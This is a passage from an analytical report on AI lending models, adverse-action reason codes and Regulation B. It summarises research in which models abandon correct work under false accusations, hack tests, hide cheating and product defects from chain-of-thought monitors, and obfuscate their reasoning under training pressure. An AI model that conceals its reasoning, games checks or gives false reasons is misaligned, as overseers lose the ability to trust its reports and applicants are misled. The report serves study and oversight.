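| Kept the work without accepting blame or fully using the evidence | 4.6% |
| Accepted blame but left the work intact | 3.6% |
| Accepted blame and damaged the work | 24.8% |
| Cited the evidence for the work but damaged it anyway | 7.2% |
| Damaged the work without accepting blame or fully using the evidence | 4.6% |

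Agents therefore damaged correct work in about 37% of runs. The rate ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. In the banking and trading tasks, which are the closest to lending, it was about 30%. Mao and colleagues call the last row "silent" damage. The agent did not accept blame in these runs, but it may still have reported what it changed.

In 59% of the runs where Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work, it had first cited evidence in the work's favour. A reader who saw only its assessment might assume that it had left the work alone. Qwen-3.5-9B, a much smaller model, accepted blame in 95% of its damaging runs even though there had been no error, so an admission of error was poor evidence of one.

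Mao and colleagues also tested a rule requiring agents to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. With two models in four agent programs, the rule cut the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. Because every accusation in the benchmark was false, the test could not measure how often the rule would prevent a justified correction.

### A request to fix the reason

A lender's automated request might state that "low neighbourhood income" is not a permitted reason and require the model to choose one of the nine codes. This message is true, unlike the accusations in Mao and colleagues' tasks, but it doesn't specify whether the reason was false or merely forbidden. The easiest way for the model to comply is to cite another weakness in the application, such as the 40% debt ratio.

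The experiments suggest that many models would readily do this. Most of the models Wu tested gave up their choice when a user preferred the other one. Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its earlier answer, contrary advice moved its confidence about two and a half times as far as it should have. If the lender then asked for an explanation, the model would probably defend the new code, just as the models Shkolnikov tested defended whichever option was in the text.

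None of these studies tested reason codes, so their percentages cannot predict how often a lending model would give a false reason. A preference between two chatbot replies is also easier to abandon than a decision based on an applicant's finances. But a permitted code is a more believable substitute than most of the text the researchers inserted.

Researchers could test this directly using Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage audit. They could select applications that a model refuses in a minority neighbourhood but approves in a White one, reject the model's first reason, ask for a permitted code and then ask for an explanation. In a separate group, they could change the code themselves before asking for an explanation. Because the neighbourhood is known to have made the difference in these cases, an explanation that mentioned only collateral or debt would be incomplete.

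Meanwhile, a lender can avoid forcing the model to invent a reason by asking whether any permitted code describes the original ground for refusal, and allowing the answer "none". That answer may not be reliable either, but it would give the lender a reason to score the application again before sending a notice.

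## What does a model learn when it is trained on checked or edited outputs?

Editing one output does not change the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. If an overseer changes "low neighbourhood income" to "collateral" in today's file, the model will treat a similar applicant the same way tomorrow and will probably give the same forbidden reason. If the lender logs the raw answer, anyone who compares it with the filed answer can see the edit.

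A lender that corrects the same reason every day may prefer to train the model to stop giving it, using the log of edits as training data. The lender can train the model to imitate the corrected outputs, or reward it for each of its own outputs that passes the check. Either way, the model may start writing "collateral" on its own. There would then be no edit to log, and the raw and filed answers would match even if the outcome still depended on the neighbourhood.

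### Imitating the corrected answers

To train by imitation, a developer shows the model an application together with the corrected output and adjusts the weights to make that output more likely. If x is the application, d the decision and r\* the overseer's replacement reason, training raises this quantity:

log p(d, r\* | x) = log p(d | x) + log p(r\* | x, d)

The first term is the log probability that the model makes the decision. The second is the log probability that it gives the new reason once it has made that decision. In a reason replacement, the overseer leaves the decision unchanged, so the first term trains the model to keep making it. Only the second term trains the model to do something new, which is to give the overseer's reason for that decision.

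The invented points model refused Applicant A mainly because of the neighbourhood, but the notice cited debt ratio and credit history. In a few thousand such files, people from poorer neighbourhoods are refused while people elsewhere with the same debts are approved. The neighbourhood still helps to predict the decision, so a model that imitates these files has to keep using it, or something closely related to it, to match them.

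Other edits make better training data. For Applicant B, the overseer looked up the points and changed "Other" to "debt-to-income ratio", the real reason. A model trained on such corrections should become more accurate. If the lender had rescored Applicant A without the neighbourhood and saved the approval, the first term would push the model towards approving similar people. A lender that puts all its edits into one dataset trains the model on both good and bad edits, and the final text of each file does not show which kind of edit was made.

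Training text can also teach a model to hide its reasoning without containing any examples of hidden reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reproduced an experiment by Haskins and colleagues on a customer-support model. The training documents first taught the model to conceal product defects. Further documents explained that a monitor read the model's reasoning and that the model faced shutdown if the monitor found signs of concealment. When a product had a defect, the model denied it in 0.7% of cases before training and 55.6% afterwards. A monitor caught only 39.5% of the denials after training. The model's reasoning also became harder to read, which is more surprising than the denials because the documents deliberately taught the model to conceal defects.

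### Rewarding outputs that pass

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many outputs, software scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A lender could give a point whenever every reason the model states is on the permitted list. A model that refuses applicants because of their neighbourhood could then score equally well by approving them, by refusing them for other reasons, or by refusing them for the same reason while stating a permitted one. If the lender also rewards the model for matching the lender's past decisions, and those decisions were based on neighbourhood, only the first two options lose points.

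OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment that put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning trace. The researchers were training a reasoning model to complete partly written software until it passed a set of tests. The model sometimes cheated, for example by making the software skip the tests, and its traces often showed this openly in lines such as "Let's hack". A second model, GPT-4o, read the traces and caught far more of the cheating than a monitor that saw only the model's actions.

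The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged a trace. The penalised model cheated less than an unpenalised one and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one trace, the penalised model goes through several possible causes of a bug, then makes a change that causes the test to pass whatever the software does. The text gives no clear sign of this change beforehand.

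OpenAI made this outcome more likely by showing the monitor the model's trace but not its actions, to study the effect of supervising traces alone. An overseer who also read the code would have caught some of the cheating. Checking a stated reason against a list of permitted codes similarly leaves the action unchecked.

The full paper, *CoT Monitoring*, reports that light pressure from the penalty produced more capable and better-behaved models. OpenAI still advises developers to be extremely cautious even with light pressure, because it is hard in practice to measure when a model begins to hide its intent. A lender would face the same difficulty, because the pass rate would rise whether the model had stopped using the neighbourhood or had only stopped mentioning it.

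### Why a check on the output also changes the reasoning

The lender could respond by leaving the trace alone and scoring only the decision and its reason codes. This removes the direct pressure on the trace, but some indirect pressure remains. Call the trace z and the output y. The model writes the trace first and then the output, so the probability of the pair is:

p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

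The reward, R(y), depends only on the output. Training moves the weights in the direction that raises the average reward, which the policy gradient gives:

Policy gradient = average of R(y) · [∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z)]

The first ∇ term is the change in the weights that would make the trace more likely, and the second is the change that would make the output more likely. The same reward, R(y), multiplies both. R(y) is computed only from the output, but training still makes the trace more or less likely depending on how well the output that followed it scored.

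Suppose a model always refuses a certain application. Half of its traces discuss the neighbourhood, and 40% of those lead to a permitted code. The other half discuss debt, and 95% of those lead to a permitted code. The average pass rate is 67.5%, so neighbourhood traces pass 27.5 points less often than average and debt traces 27.5 points more often. Training on the output alone will make neighbourhood traces rarer, even though the model refuses the applicant every time. If both kinds of trace passed equally often, the first term would average out to zero.

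*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect conditional feedback spillover, because the output is conditional on the trace before it. The paper also identifies a second effect, parametric feedback spillover, which comes from the other term. The same weights (or parameters) produce both the trace and the output. When training changes them so that the output stops mentioning a subject, the trace may stop mentioning it too, even if training doesn't reward the trace for this.

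They propose a remedy for each. The first, "mind and face", uses one model to write the trace and another to write the output, so that changes to the second model's weights cannot affect the first. The second, reward targeting, splits the reward into a task reward T(y), for getting the right answer, and a penalty P(y), for forbidden content in the output. The penalty then no longer acts on the trace:

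Targeted gradient = average of T(y) · ∇ log p(z | x) + [T(y) + P(y)] · ∇ log p(y | x, z)

Training still makes the trace better at solving the task, but it no longer favours traces merely because an acceptable output followed. Each remedy addresses only one kind of spillover, so there is reason to use both.

Drori and colleagues tested all this on three tasks with Qwen models of four to fourteen billion parameters, and averaged ten runs for each result. They never used the trace to compute the penalty.

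| Task | What the penalty targeted in the output | Effect on the trace | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a puzzle answer that the model could find only by reading the checking program | Mentioning the checking program | The model mentioned reading it less often but still submitted the right answer | The mentions returned and the reward stayed high |
| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | Writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it returned at the same reward |
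| Answer a question whose "correct" answer was random but given in a hint | Mentioning the hint | The model mentioned the hint much less often but still used it | The mentions returned, but the reward fell almost to zero |

The first and third tasks are the best evidence of obfuscation, because the model could not have succeeded without the behaviour it had stopped mentioning. In an earlier version of the puzzle task, the model sometimes read the checking program and claimed in the same turn that it could not. The polynomial task is weaker evidence, because a model that no longer writes the expanded derivative may be solving the problem another way. The researchers accept that this is a change in reasoning and does not prove that the model is hiding anything.

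The puzzle and hint tasks left the model no honest way to succeed. In the puzzle task, the researchers had randomly altered the correct answer so that solving the puzzle would not produce it. The results therefore show that a behaviour can continue after the trace stops mentioning it, but they do not show how often this would happen with a model that was free to change its behaviour, such as a lending model that can approve the loan.

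### Does the habit carry over to new tasks?

Hadida and colleagues (2026), whose work Anwar and colleagues cite, found that obfuscation can spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. For example, a lender might train a model on mortgage refusals and then use it for credit cards. If the model learned to obfuscate in mortgage files, it might also do so in credit card files.

The researchers used four sets of multiple-choice questions in which the prompt leaked information that the model was told to ignore. One set leaked the grader's scores, which were wrong, and another leaked the user's opinion. Training rewarded two Qwen models for following the leak and penalised them for revealing it. In some runs the penalty applied to the trace, and in others only to the summary that a user would read. They trained each model on three of the sets, then tested it on the fourth and on medical questions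 in which the user held a dangerous false belief.

When the penalty applied to the trace, the models followed the leak almost every time on the training tasks, and the monitor flagged almost none of their traces. The same pattern appeared on the unfamiliar tasks, including the medical ones, and also when the penalty applied only to the summary. One model claimed in its trace to be unsure about basic first aid, then gave the user's preferred answer, essential oils, to a question about treating a burn.

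The size of this effect is less certain than its existence. The published graphs show the clearest examples from four runs. In training, the leaked information always appeared inside special tags. When the researchers instead worked it into ordinary sentences, the larger model's obfuscation carried over to two of the four held-out sets, did not carry over to a third, and showed mixed results on the last. The models were also small, and they could follow a leaked answer without any written reasoning. Obfuscation is presumably harder when a model must write out the steps to solve a problem.

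### Accidents at AI companies

Most of these experiments were designed to produce obfuscation. Companies have also put training pressure on reasoning traces by mistake, and those cases give some idea of what happens under more ordinary conditions.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's main figures. The run was small and was not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe the training of Gemini 4 Argon itself.

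Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% is the fall in the vocabulary of cheating, which was much steeper than the fall in the number of shortcuts the model admitted to. If shortcuts increased in line with the 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A manager who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the model was taking more shortcuts.

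Google also had a comparable run in which the scorer no longer had access to the traces. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the direct penalty caused the fall in the first. The result is also mildly reassuring about spillover, because if the second run still penalised shortcuts in the output, the effect on the trace was too small to notice.

OpenAI's findings are more reassuring still. Some of its recent models were trained with graders, language models that score the output, that could also see the reasoning. OpenAI found no clear sign that this made the reasoning traces less useful to a monitor, though it could not rule out subtler effects. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Letting a grader see a trace puts weaker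 pressure on it than penalising it for its contents, which may explain the difference from Google's run.

Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that if a developer uses the affected models' reasoning traces to start training a new model's reasoning, the new model could inherit some of the obfuscation by imitation. A lender that bought and fine-tuned that model would then have the problem before training on any edits, and could not detect it from its own files.

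### Leaving the reasoning alone

OpenAI recommends that developers not put strong pressure on traces. A trace may then contain things that a company would not want customers to read, so OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise it or clean it up. A lender, for example, would keep the original trace for auditors and give the applicant an edited account. The model would not learn from the edit. But the applicant would depend on the edited account being right, and someone would have to compare it with the original.

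Separating the writer of the trace from the writer of the output, as in mind and face, gives stronger protection in theory. Its drawbacks were modest in the puzzle and polynomial tasks. In the task with hints, however, each remedy alone preserved mentions of the hint but lost some reward, and using both made the model almost useless at the task. These three small tasks can't show which of these outcomes to expect from a lending model.

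Some pressure on traces may be harmless. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, sort rewards by whether the model can satisfy them honestly:

- **In conflict.** A trace that scores well cannot describe the work needed for a good output. A ban on discussing cheating is in conflict with a test that the model passes by cheating.
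- **Orthogonal.** An honest trace can also score well. A model told to reason in capital letters can still describe everything it does.
- **Aligned.** A trace that scores well leads to a better output, as when a developer rewards sound steps in a proof.

They trained models on two tasks, tracking a series of coin flips and planting a flaw in software. The traces became much less useful to a monitor under rewards in conflict, but stayed useful under the other two kinds. Training on rewards in conflict was also harder and needed strong pressure, because language models tend to write down what they are doing. That would help explain why OpenAI found so little damage.

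A ban on mentioning the neighbourhood could belong to either of the first two groups, depending on which decisions the lender rewards. If the lender rewards the model for reproducing past decisions that depended on the neighbourhood, the ban conflicts with the reward, and that conflict leads the model to hide the neighbourhood's influence. If the lender removes that influence from the rewarded decisions before imposing the ban, a trace that mentions only debt and income can describe everything the model needs to do.

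### Training readable reasoning back

A lender may discover the problem only after training. Anwar and colleagues show that further training can repair much of the damage. Their method, published in October 2026, rewards a trace for carrying information about the output that follows it:

Reward for a trace = [log p(y | x, z) − log (average of p(y | x, zₖ))] ÷ length of y

The model writes several traces (z₁, z₂, ...) for the same prompt. The formula compares the log probability of an output after its own trace with the log of its average probability after all the traces. If "deny, debt ratio" has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the only other one, the average is 0.5 and the difference in natural logs is 0.47. If the output is equally likely after every trace, the reward is zero, because reading the trace would not help predict what the model will do.

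The method focuses on the least informative traces. A second term discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given trace, since it could otherwise earn the reward by inventing a private code. No monitor is used in training, so the model gets no practice at avoiding one.

The researchers tried the method on the customer-support model that denied defects and on a coding model that another round of training had taught to cheat and hide its cheating.

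| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: solved the task properly | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Coding: cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding: false alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Support: denied a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Support: disclosed a defect | 17.3% | 74.6% |
| Support: denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying the rates together gives a fall in undetected cheating from about 85% of the coding model's attempts to about 17%, and a fall in the support model's undetected denials from about 34% of cases to under 2%. Longer traces do not explain the improvement in coding. When the researchers simply rewarded length until the traces were equally long, the monitor still caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

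The repair was incomplete, though. The monitor still missed more than three-fifths of the remaining cheating in the coding task, and the support model had denied almost no defects before anyone taught it to. Anwar and colleagues say more work is needed to find out whether the gains survive further training or attempts at evasion.

Much of the gain came from a change in what the models did. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, where a model behaves as before but its trace now shows the behaviour, from replacement, where both the trace and the behaviour change. The coding model mostly switched to reasoning that led to honest solutions. This is welcome in a coding assistant, but an auditor who wants to know why a lender refused people last year would need the old model, and would learn little from a retrained one that decides differently.

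The method has a further problem with credit decisions, because it rewards a trace for predicting the output, and the output includes the stated reason. A trace that discusses only debt, followed by "deny, debt ratio", would score well even if the model would have approved the same person in another neighbourhood. The method compares traces for one application, so it never tests what happens when the application changes. Anwar and colleagues do find signs that traces became more faithful on the coding and customer-support tasks, where the traces influenced the output more and agreed with it more often. However, a misleading trace could also influence the output and agree with it.

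### How far this applies to reason codes

None of these experiments trained a model on credit reason codes. The closest is *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025), which gave models useful information, told them not to use it, and measured whether they used it and whether they admitted doing so. The main model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B, which also appeared in the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues.

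In one task, the model solved algebra problems with the solution visible but was told not to use it. In the other, it chose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone with a stated profession, and was told to avoid stereotypes. The researchers measured the influence of the forbidden information by removing it (for example, replacing "toolmaker" with "person") and seeing how the answers changed. The neighbourhood swap in the mortgage audit works the same way.

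Before any training, they had the model write 16 answers to each question and used a reward model, which scores text in place of a human judge, to select the best. This changes only which text ends up in the record, as in the Santander experiment, and leaves the model unaltered.

| Measure | One answer | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra: correct with the solution in view | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Algebra: difference the solution made | 18.8 points | 15.0 points |
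| Algebra: admitted using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers with the profession in view | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: difference the profession made | 7.6 points | 20.9 points |
| Pronouns: acknowledged the profession | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The algebra result is weaker than it first looks, because picking the best of 16 answers also improved accuracy when the solution was missing, from about 56% to 79%. The solution therefore made slightly less difference than it did before this selection. The pronoun result is more worrying. Stereotyped answers became much more common when the profession was included, but stayed close to half, the rate expected by chance, when it was left out. The profession's influence grew by 13 points, while acknowledgement of it grew by seven. An overseer who asks a lending model for several answers and files the one that reads best could make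 the records worse in the same way.

Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model to prefer the answers that the reward models ranked highest over those they ranked lowest. They made eight comparisons, covering two tasks, two reward models and two ways of generating answers. In seven, the forbidden information had more influence after training than before, and acknowledgement of it either grew more slowly or fell.

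Their remedy is to tell the reward model whether the answer changes when the forbidden information is removed. If it does, the reward model can mark down an explanation that leaves that information out. In their tests, this made misleading explanations less common. A lender could do the same by running each application again with a different neighbourhood and giving the result to the person or model that scores the stated reasons. The check would then depend partly on how the model decided, but it would catch only the influences that somebody had thought to test.

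The policy gradient applies to any reward, including one for permitted codes, so a lender cannot assume that scoring only the codes won't change the reasoning. The gradient does not determine how large the effect will be, and the percentages from coding and puzzle tasks are no guide to its size in lending, because those tasks often rewarded the model for cheating. A lending model gains from using the neighbourhood only if its training rewards decisions that follow the neighbourhood.

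In another respect, hiding a reason may be easier in credit decisions than in software. The models in the mortgage audit gave only a decision and a few reason codes in two lines. They could decide without writing any reasoning, so the tendency to think aloud that Kaufmann and colleagues describe offers little protection. A false code citing debt is also much harder to notice than a software test that always passes, since most applicants have some debt.

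Extending the mortgage audit could settle much of this. Researchers could train one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on overseers' replacement reasons and reward another for giving permitted codes, then measure the gap in mortgage refusals between minority and White neighbourhoods again. If the codes became specific and acceptable but the gap barely changed, the training would have changed the models' explanations without much reducing the discrimination.

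## Which reasons must a lender give after an edit or an override?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Regulation B sets conditions that a lender's stated reasons must meet, but US law has no list of permitted reasons. A lender can therefore break the law even if it trains its model to give only permitted codes.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender's reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones. A lender may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official interpretation, published with the rule, the reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

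A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But it must name the factor even if the applicant would not see its connection to credit. The interpretation's example is the age of a car. An overseer therefore can't remove a principal reason just because it would puzzle the applicant.

The lender can also leave the reasons out of the notice and tell applicants that they have a right to ask for them. Applicants have 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer, so it may be writing its reasons three months after the notice. If the lender waits until then to ask a language model why the applicant was refused, the model might construct a new explanation. The lender must still give the factors actually considered.

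A lender also cannot satisfy Regulation B by copying the factors that lowered an applicant's credit score into an empty reason field. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to disclose the main factors when it uses a score to refuse someone, but they explain only the score, and the lender may have refused for another reason. Nor can a lender give "incomplete application" as the reason if it had enough information to decide. In the mortgage audit, Qwen often gave that code along with several others, which would make it hard for a lender to argue that it had too little information to decide.

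### Scoring models, underwriters and combinations

When a scoring system refuses an application, the lender must give only reasons that relate to factors the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. Applicant A's edited notice meets the first requirement, because the model scored both stated factors, but not the second, because it omits the neighbourhood, which was the main reason. If the model in the mortgage example ignored the property, giving "collateral" as the reason meets neither requirement.

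When a person makes the decision, the reasons the lender gives must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. The Citibank employee who refused an applicant and then asked a colleague for reasons to use should have had reasons before refusing.

Many lenders combine the two. When they do, the reasons must, under the interpretation, come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. The table shows how this rule applies to edits and overrides.

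| What happened | Reasons the lender must give |
|---|---|
| The model refuses, and an overseer changes only the stated reason | The main factors the model scored |
| The model passes the application, but an underwriter refuses it | The main factors the underwriter reviewed, even if the model also scored them |
| The score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal, and an underwriter then refuses | Factors from both the score and the underwriter's review |
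| A fixed rule refuses the application automatically | The specific factor in the rule |
| The model refuses, but an underwriter approves the loan as requested | None |

Unlike a reason replacement, an override therefore changes where the reasons must come from. The final notices for Applicants B and C both comply. Applicant B's notice needed the edit because "Other" alone is not specific.

The interpretation does not require any one method for selecting reasons. It describes two, which compare the applicant with those who just passed or with all applicants, and any other method must produce substantially similar results. Both pick from the factors that the system scored. Even if a lender treats its substitutions as part of its method, a table that turns "neighbourhood income" into "collateral" would meet this requirement only if collateral would have been among the main factors anyway.

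### Two unsettled cases

The interpretation does not directly cover an underwriter who reviews a model's refusal and agrees with it. If the underwriter only clicks "confirm", the model has made the decision and the reasons are the factors it used. If the underwriter reassesses the application and is free to approve it, the case seems closer to the grey band, and the reasons should probably come from both. The answer depends on what the underwriter did, because a lender's written procedure may describe a full review when its staff spend ten seconds on each file.

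It is also unclear how Regulation B classifies a language model that decides applications. The regulation sets statistical criteria for credit scoring systems, which matter mainly for how a lender may use an applicant's age. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) requires a lender to validate a scoring system on its own data, and defines any system that does not meet the criteria as "judgmental". A general-purpose model that reads an application and answers "deny" would probably not qualify as a scoring system. But the comment on judgmental systems refers to the factors reviewed by "the person making the decision", and no person makes the decision when the model decides.

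The gap may not matter much, because the general requirement covers every factor "considered or scored by a creditor", and a lender that adopts a model's refusal would struggle to argue that it had considered nothing. Establishing the actual reasons is harder, because a language model's own list of reasons may be wrong and the lender would have to test the decision rather than rely on that list.

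### When the real reason is not on the form

Regulation B includes sample notices with a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that a lender using AI may not rely on the checklist when none of the items is accurate. It quotes Appendix C of the regulation, under which a lender does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". The lender has to change the form, or tick "other" and write in the real reason.

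One example in the circular is close to the mortgage case. A model rejects an applicant because of their profession, and the lender writes "insufficient projected income". The lender may sincerely believe that the profession matters because it affects future earnings, but the CFPB thought this would probably still break the rule. Similarly, a lender that writes "collateral" because houses in poor neighbourhoods are harder to resell is giving its theory of why the neighbourhood matters instead of naming the neighbourhood as the reason.

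The circular applied similar reasoning to vague labels. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop would probably need to give details, such as the type of shop or the goods, rather than just "purchasing history". In a milder example from Appendix C, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" instead of the form's "insufficient credit references".

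The software check in the mortgage example, which rejects any reason outside a fixed list, can therefore cause a lender to commit a violation. Consumer Compliance Outlook notes that the CFPB had already said Regulation B does not require any particular list. Allowing "Other" with a written explanation would avoid the problem, provided someone verified that the explanation was true.

The circular states explicitly that naming a factor does not make it lawful to use. If the neighbourhood was an unlawful ground for refusal, an accurate notice discloses that violation. Editing the neighbourhood out of the notice is a second violation.

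The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) deals with models so complex that the lender cannot identify the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB took the position that the notice rule applies whatever technology the lender uses, so a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving accurate reasons. A lender cannot defend a violation by saying that it does not understand its own model. In a note, the CFPB added that explanation tools applied after the decision only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations, which might not be possible with some models.

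### What remains after the CFPB withdrew its guidance

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In its Federal Register (2025) notice, it criticises some of the guidance in general terms for going beyond the statutes, but does not object specifically to either circular. The CFPB says it withdrew the guidance because it now wants to issue guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, because it is cutting back enforcement, and because it does not believe that anyone's reliance on non-binding guidance is a reason to keep it. The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", so the CFPB could reissue either circular.

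The circulars never had the force of law, and much of their content came from the regulation, its appendix and its official interpretation, none of which the CFPB withdrew.

| Point | Where it appears | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons must describe the factors actually considered or scored | Official interpretation | In force |
| The closest item on the form will not do if it is not the real reason | Appendix C | In force |
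| A complex model is no excuse | Circular 2022-03 | Withdrawn, but the rule has no exception for complex models |
| A lender must be able to validate its explanation tool | Circular 2022-03 | Withdrawn, and not stated in the notice rule |
| "Insufficient projected income" is probably wrong for a refusal over profession | Circular 2023-03 | Withdrawn, but follows fairly directly from Appendix C |

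The most significant loss is the point about validation. A lender that sends a false reason still breaks the rule, whether or not it tested its explanation tool. But a lender that never tested its tool can now argue that the notice rule didn't require testing, and that a regulator must find an inaccurate notice before acting. The counterargument is that a lender can't know its reasons are accurate without some kind of test.

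### What the 2026 amendments changed

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, mostly to remove the "effects test". Under this test, also called disparate impact, a neutral-looking policy can count as discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the lender has no legitimate justification for it. The CFPB now reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as covering only intentional discrimination. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups. It takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

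The amendments do not change § 1002.9, its official interpretation or the sample notices in Appendix C. The CFPB states that the new rule creates no new or revised disclosure requirements. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still has the same requirements for scoring systems, underwriters and combinations of the two.

But they may change what happens after an honest notice. Suppose a model refuses more people from poor neighbourhoods, most of whom belong to minorities, and nobody at the lender intended this. In the CFPB's view, the policy no longer violates the Act unless the lender designed or used the neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. The lender would still have to name the neighbourhood in the notice if it was a principal reason. In theory, the lender now has less motive to hide that reason, since it is less likely to expose the lender to a claim under this Act.

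The lender still faces legal risk. Greenberg Traurig points out that courts do not have to accept the CFPB's reading, that applicants can sue under the Act themselves, and that disparate-impact claims are possible under New York and Illinois law. The CFPB acknowledges in its rule that the Supreme Court has allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans. The models in the audit by Agarwal and colleagues also received the neighbourhood's minority share directly, and a lender would struggle to call that input racially neutral.

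### Findings against lenders

The CFPB had begun checking how lenders choose their reasons before it withdrew the circulars. *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), published that January, covers examinations of car-loan companies whose scoring models sometimes used more than a thousand variables. The companies had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the rule, and had not validated that their process for selecting reasons gave accurate results. Examiners told them to test the process. The companies changed their policies and sent in reports on their validation work, which the CFPB was still reviewing.

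This is evidence of untested methods, but the CFPB does not report how many applicants received a wrong reason. It does not name the companies, and there may have been only one, because it uses the plural to protect their identity. This part of the report does not mention overrides. The examiners also cited Circular 2022-03 when they demanded validation, so that demand would be harder to make in the same terms today.

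The Massachusetts case against Earnest is closer to the problem of edited reasons. The state's Attorney General alleged that choosing another reason from a drop-down menu when the real one was missing violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B if the result was inaccurate, and therefore also violated the state's consumer protection law. The allegation follows the rule against ticking the closest item.

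The Attorney General made separate allegations about overrides. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation, but until 2018 underwriters could in practice change both decisions and prices themselves. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance them. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. The Attorney General called these practices unfair or deceptive under state law, but did not allege that failing to record an override itself breached the notice rule.

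That distinction makes sense because § 1002.9 governs what the lender tells the applicant. But when an underwriter overrides the model and refuses the application, the stated reasons must be the factors the underwriter reviewed. A lender with no record of the review can send a plausible notice but cannot show that it is accurate. The settlement accordingly requires Earnest to keep data on how it used the model's prediction in each application. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest will also stop using the college default rate and the automatic rule on immigration status.

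The settlement defines "judgmental underwriting" as a person using discretion to assess an applicant's creditworthiness, and excludes people who only enter data or validate documents. By that definition, an overseer who swaps one reason code for another has not made a credit judgement, which supports treating the refusal as the model's decision. But the definition applies only to this settlement, and no court ruled on the disputed allegations.

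State cases like this one may become more important as the CFPB reduces its enforcement. In its withdrawal notice, the CFPB points out that states and other federal agencies have overlapping powers.

### The European Union and Colorado

Regulation B requires a lender to give the reasons for its own decision, and these include the model's reasons only when the model's result determined that decision. EU data protection law focuses instead on the automated process. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how much the result would have changed with different data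 could be.

An overseer's substitute reason would also fail this test, since it does not describe the procedure actually applied. The EU right also covers how a factor affected the result, which the US Regulation B does not require a lender to explain. But trade secrets can limit what the customer sees. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal them, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

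The right applies only if the decision is automated. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it. A lender therefore cannot avoid the right by having an employee simply follow the score. If an underwriter actually reassesses the application, the decision may fall outside the right, but it is unclear how much reassessment that takes.

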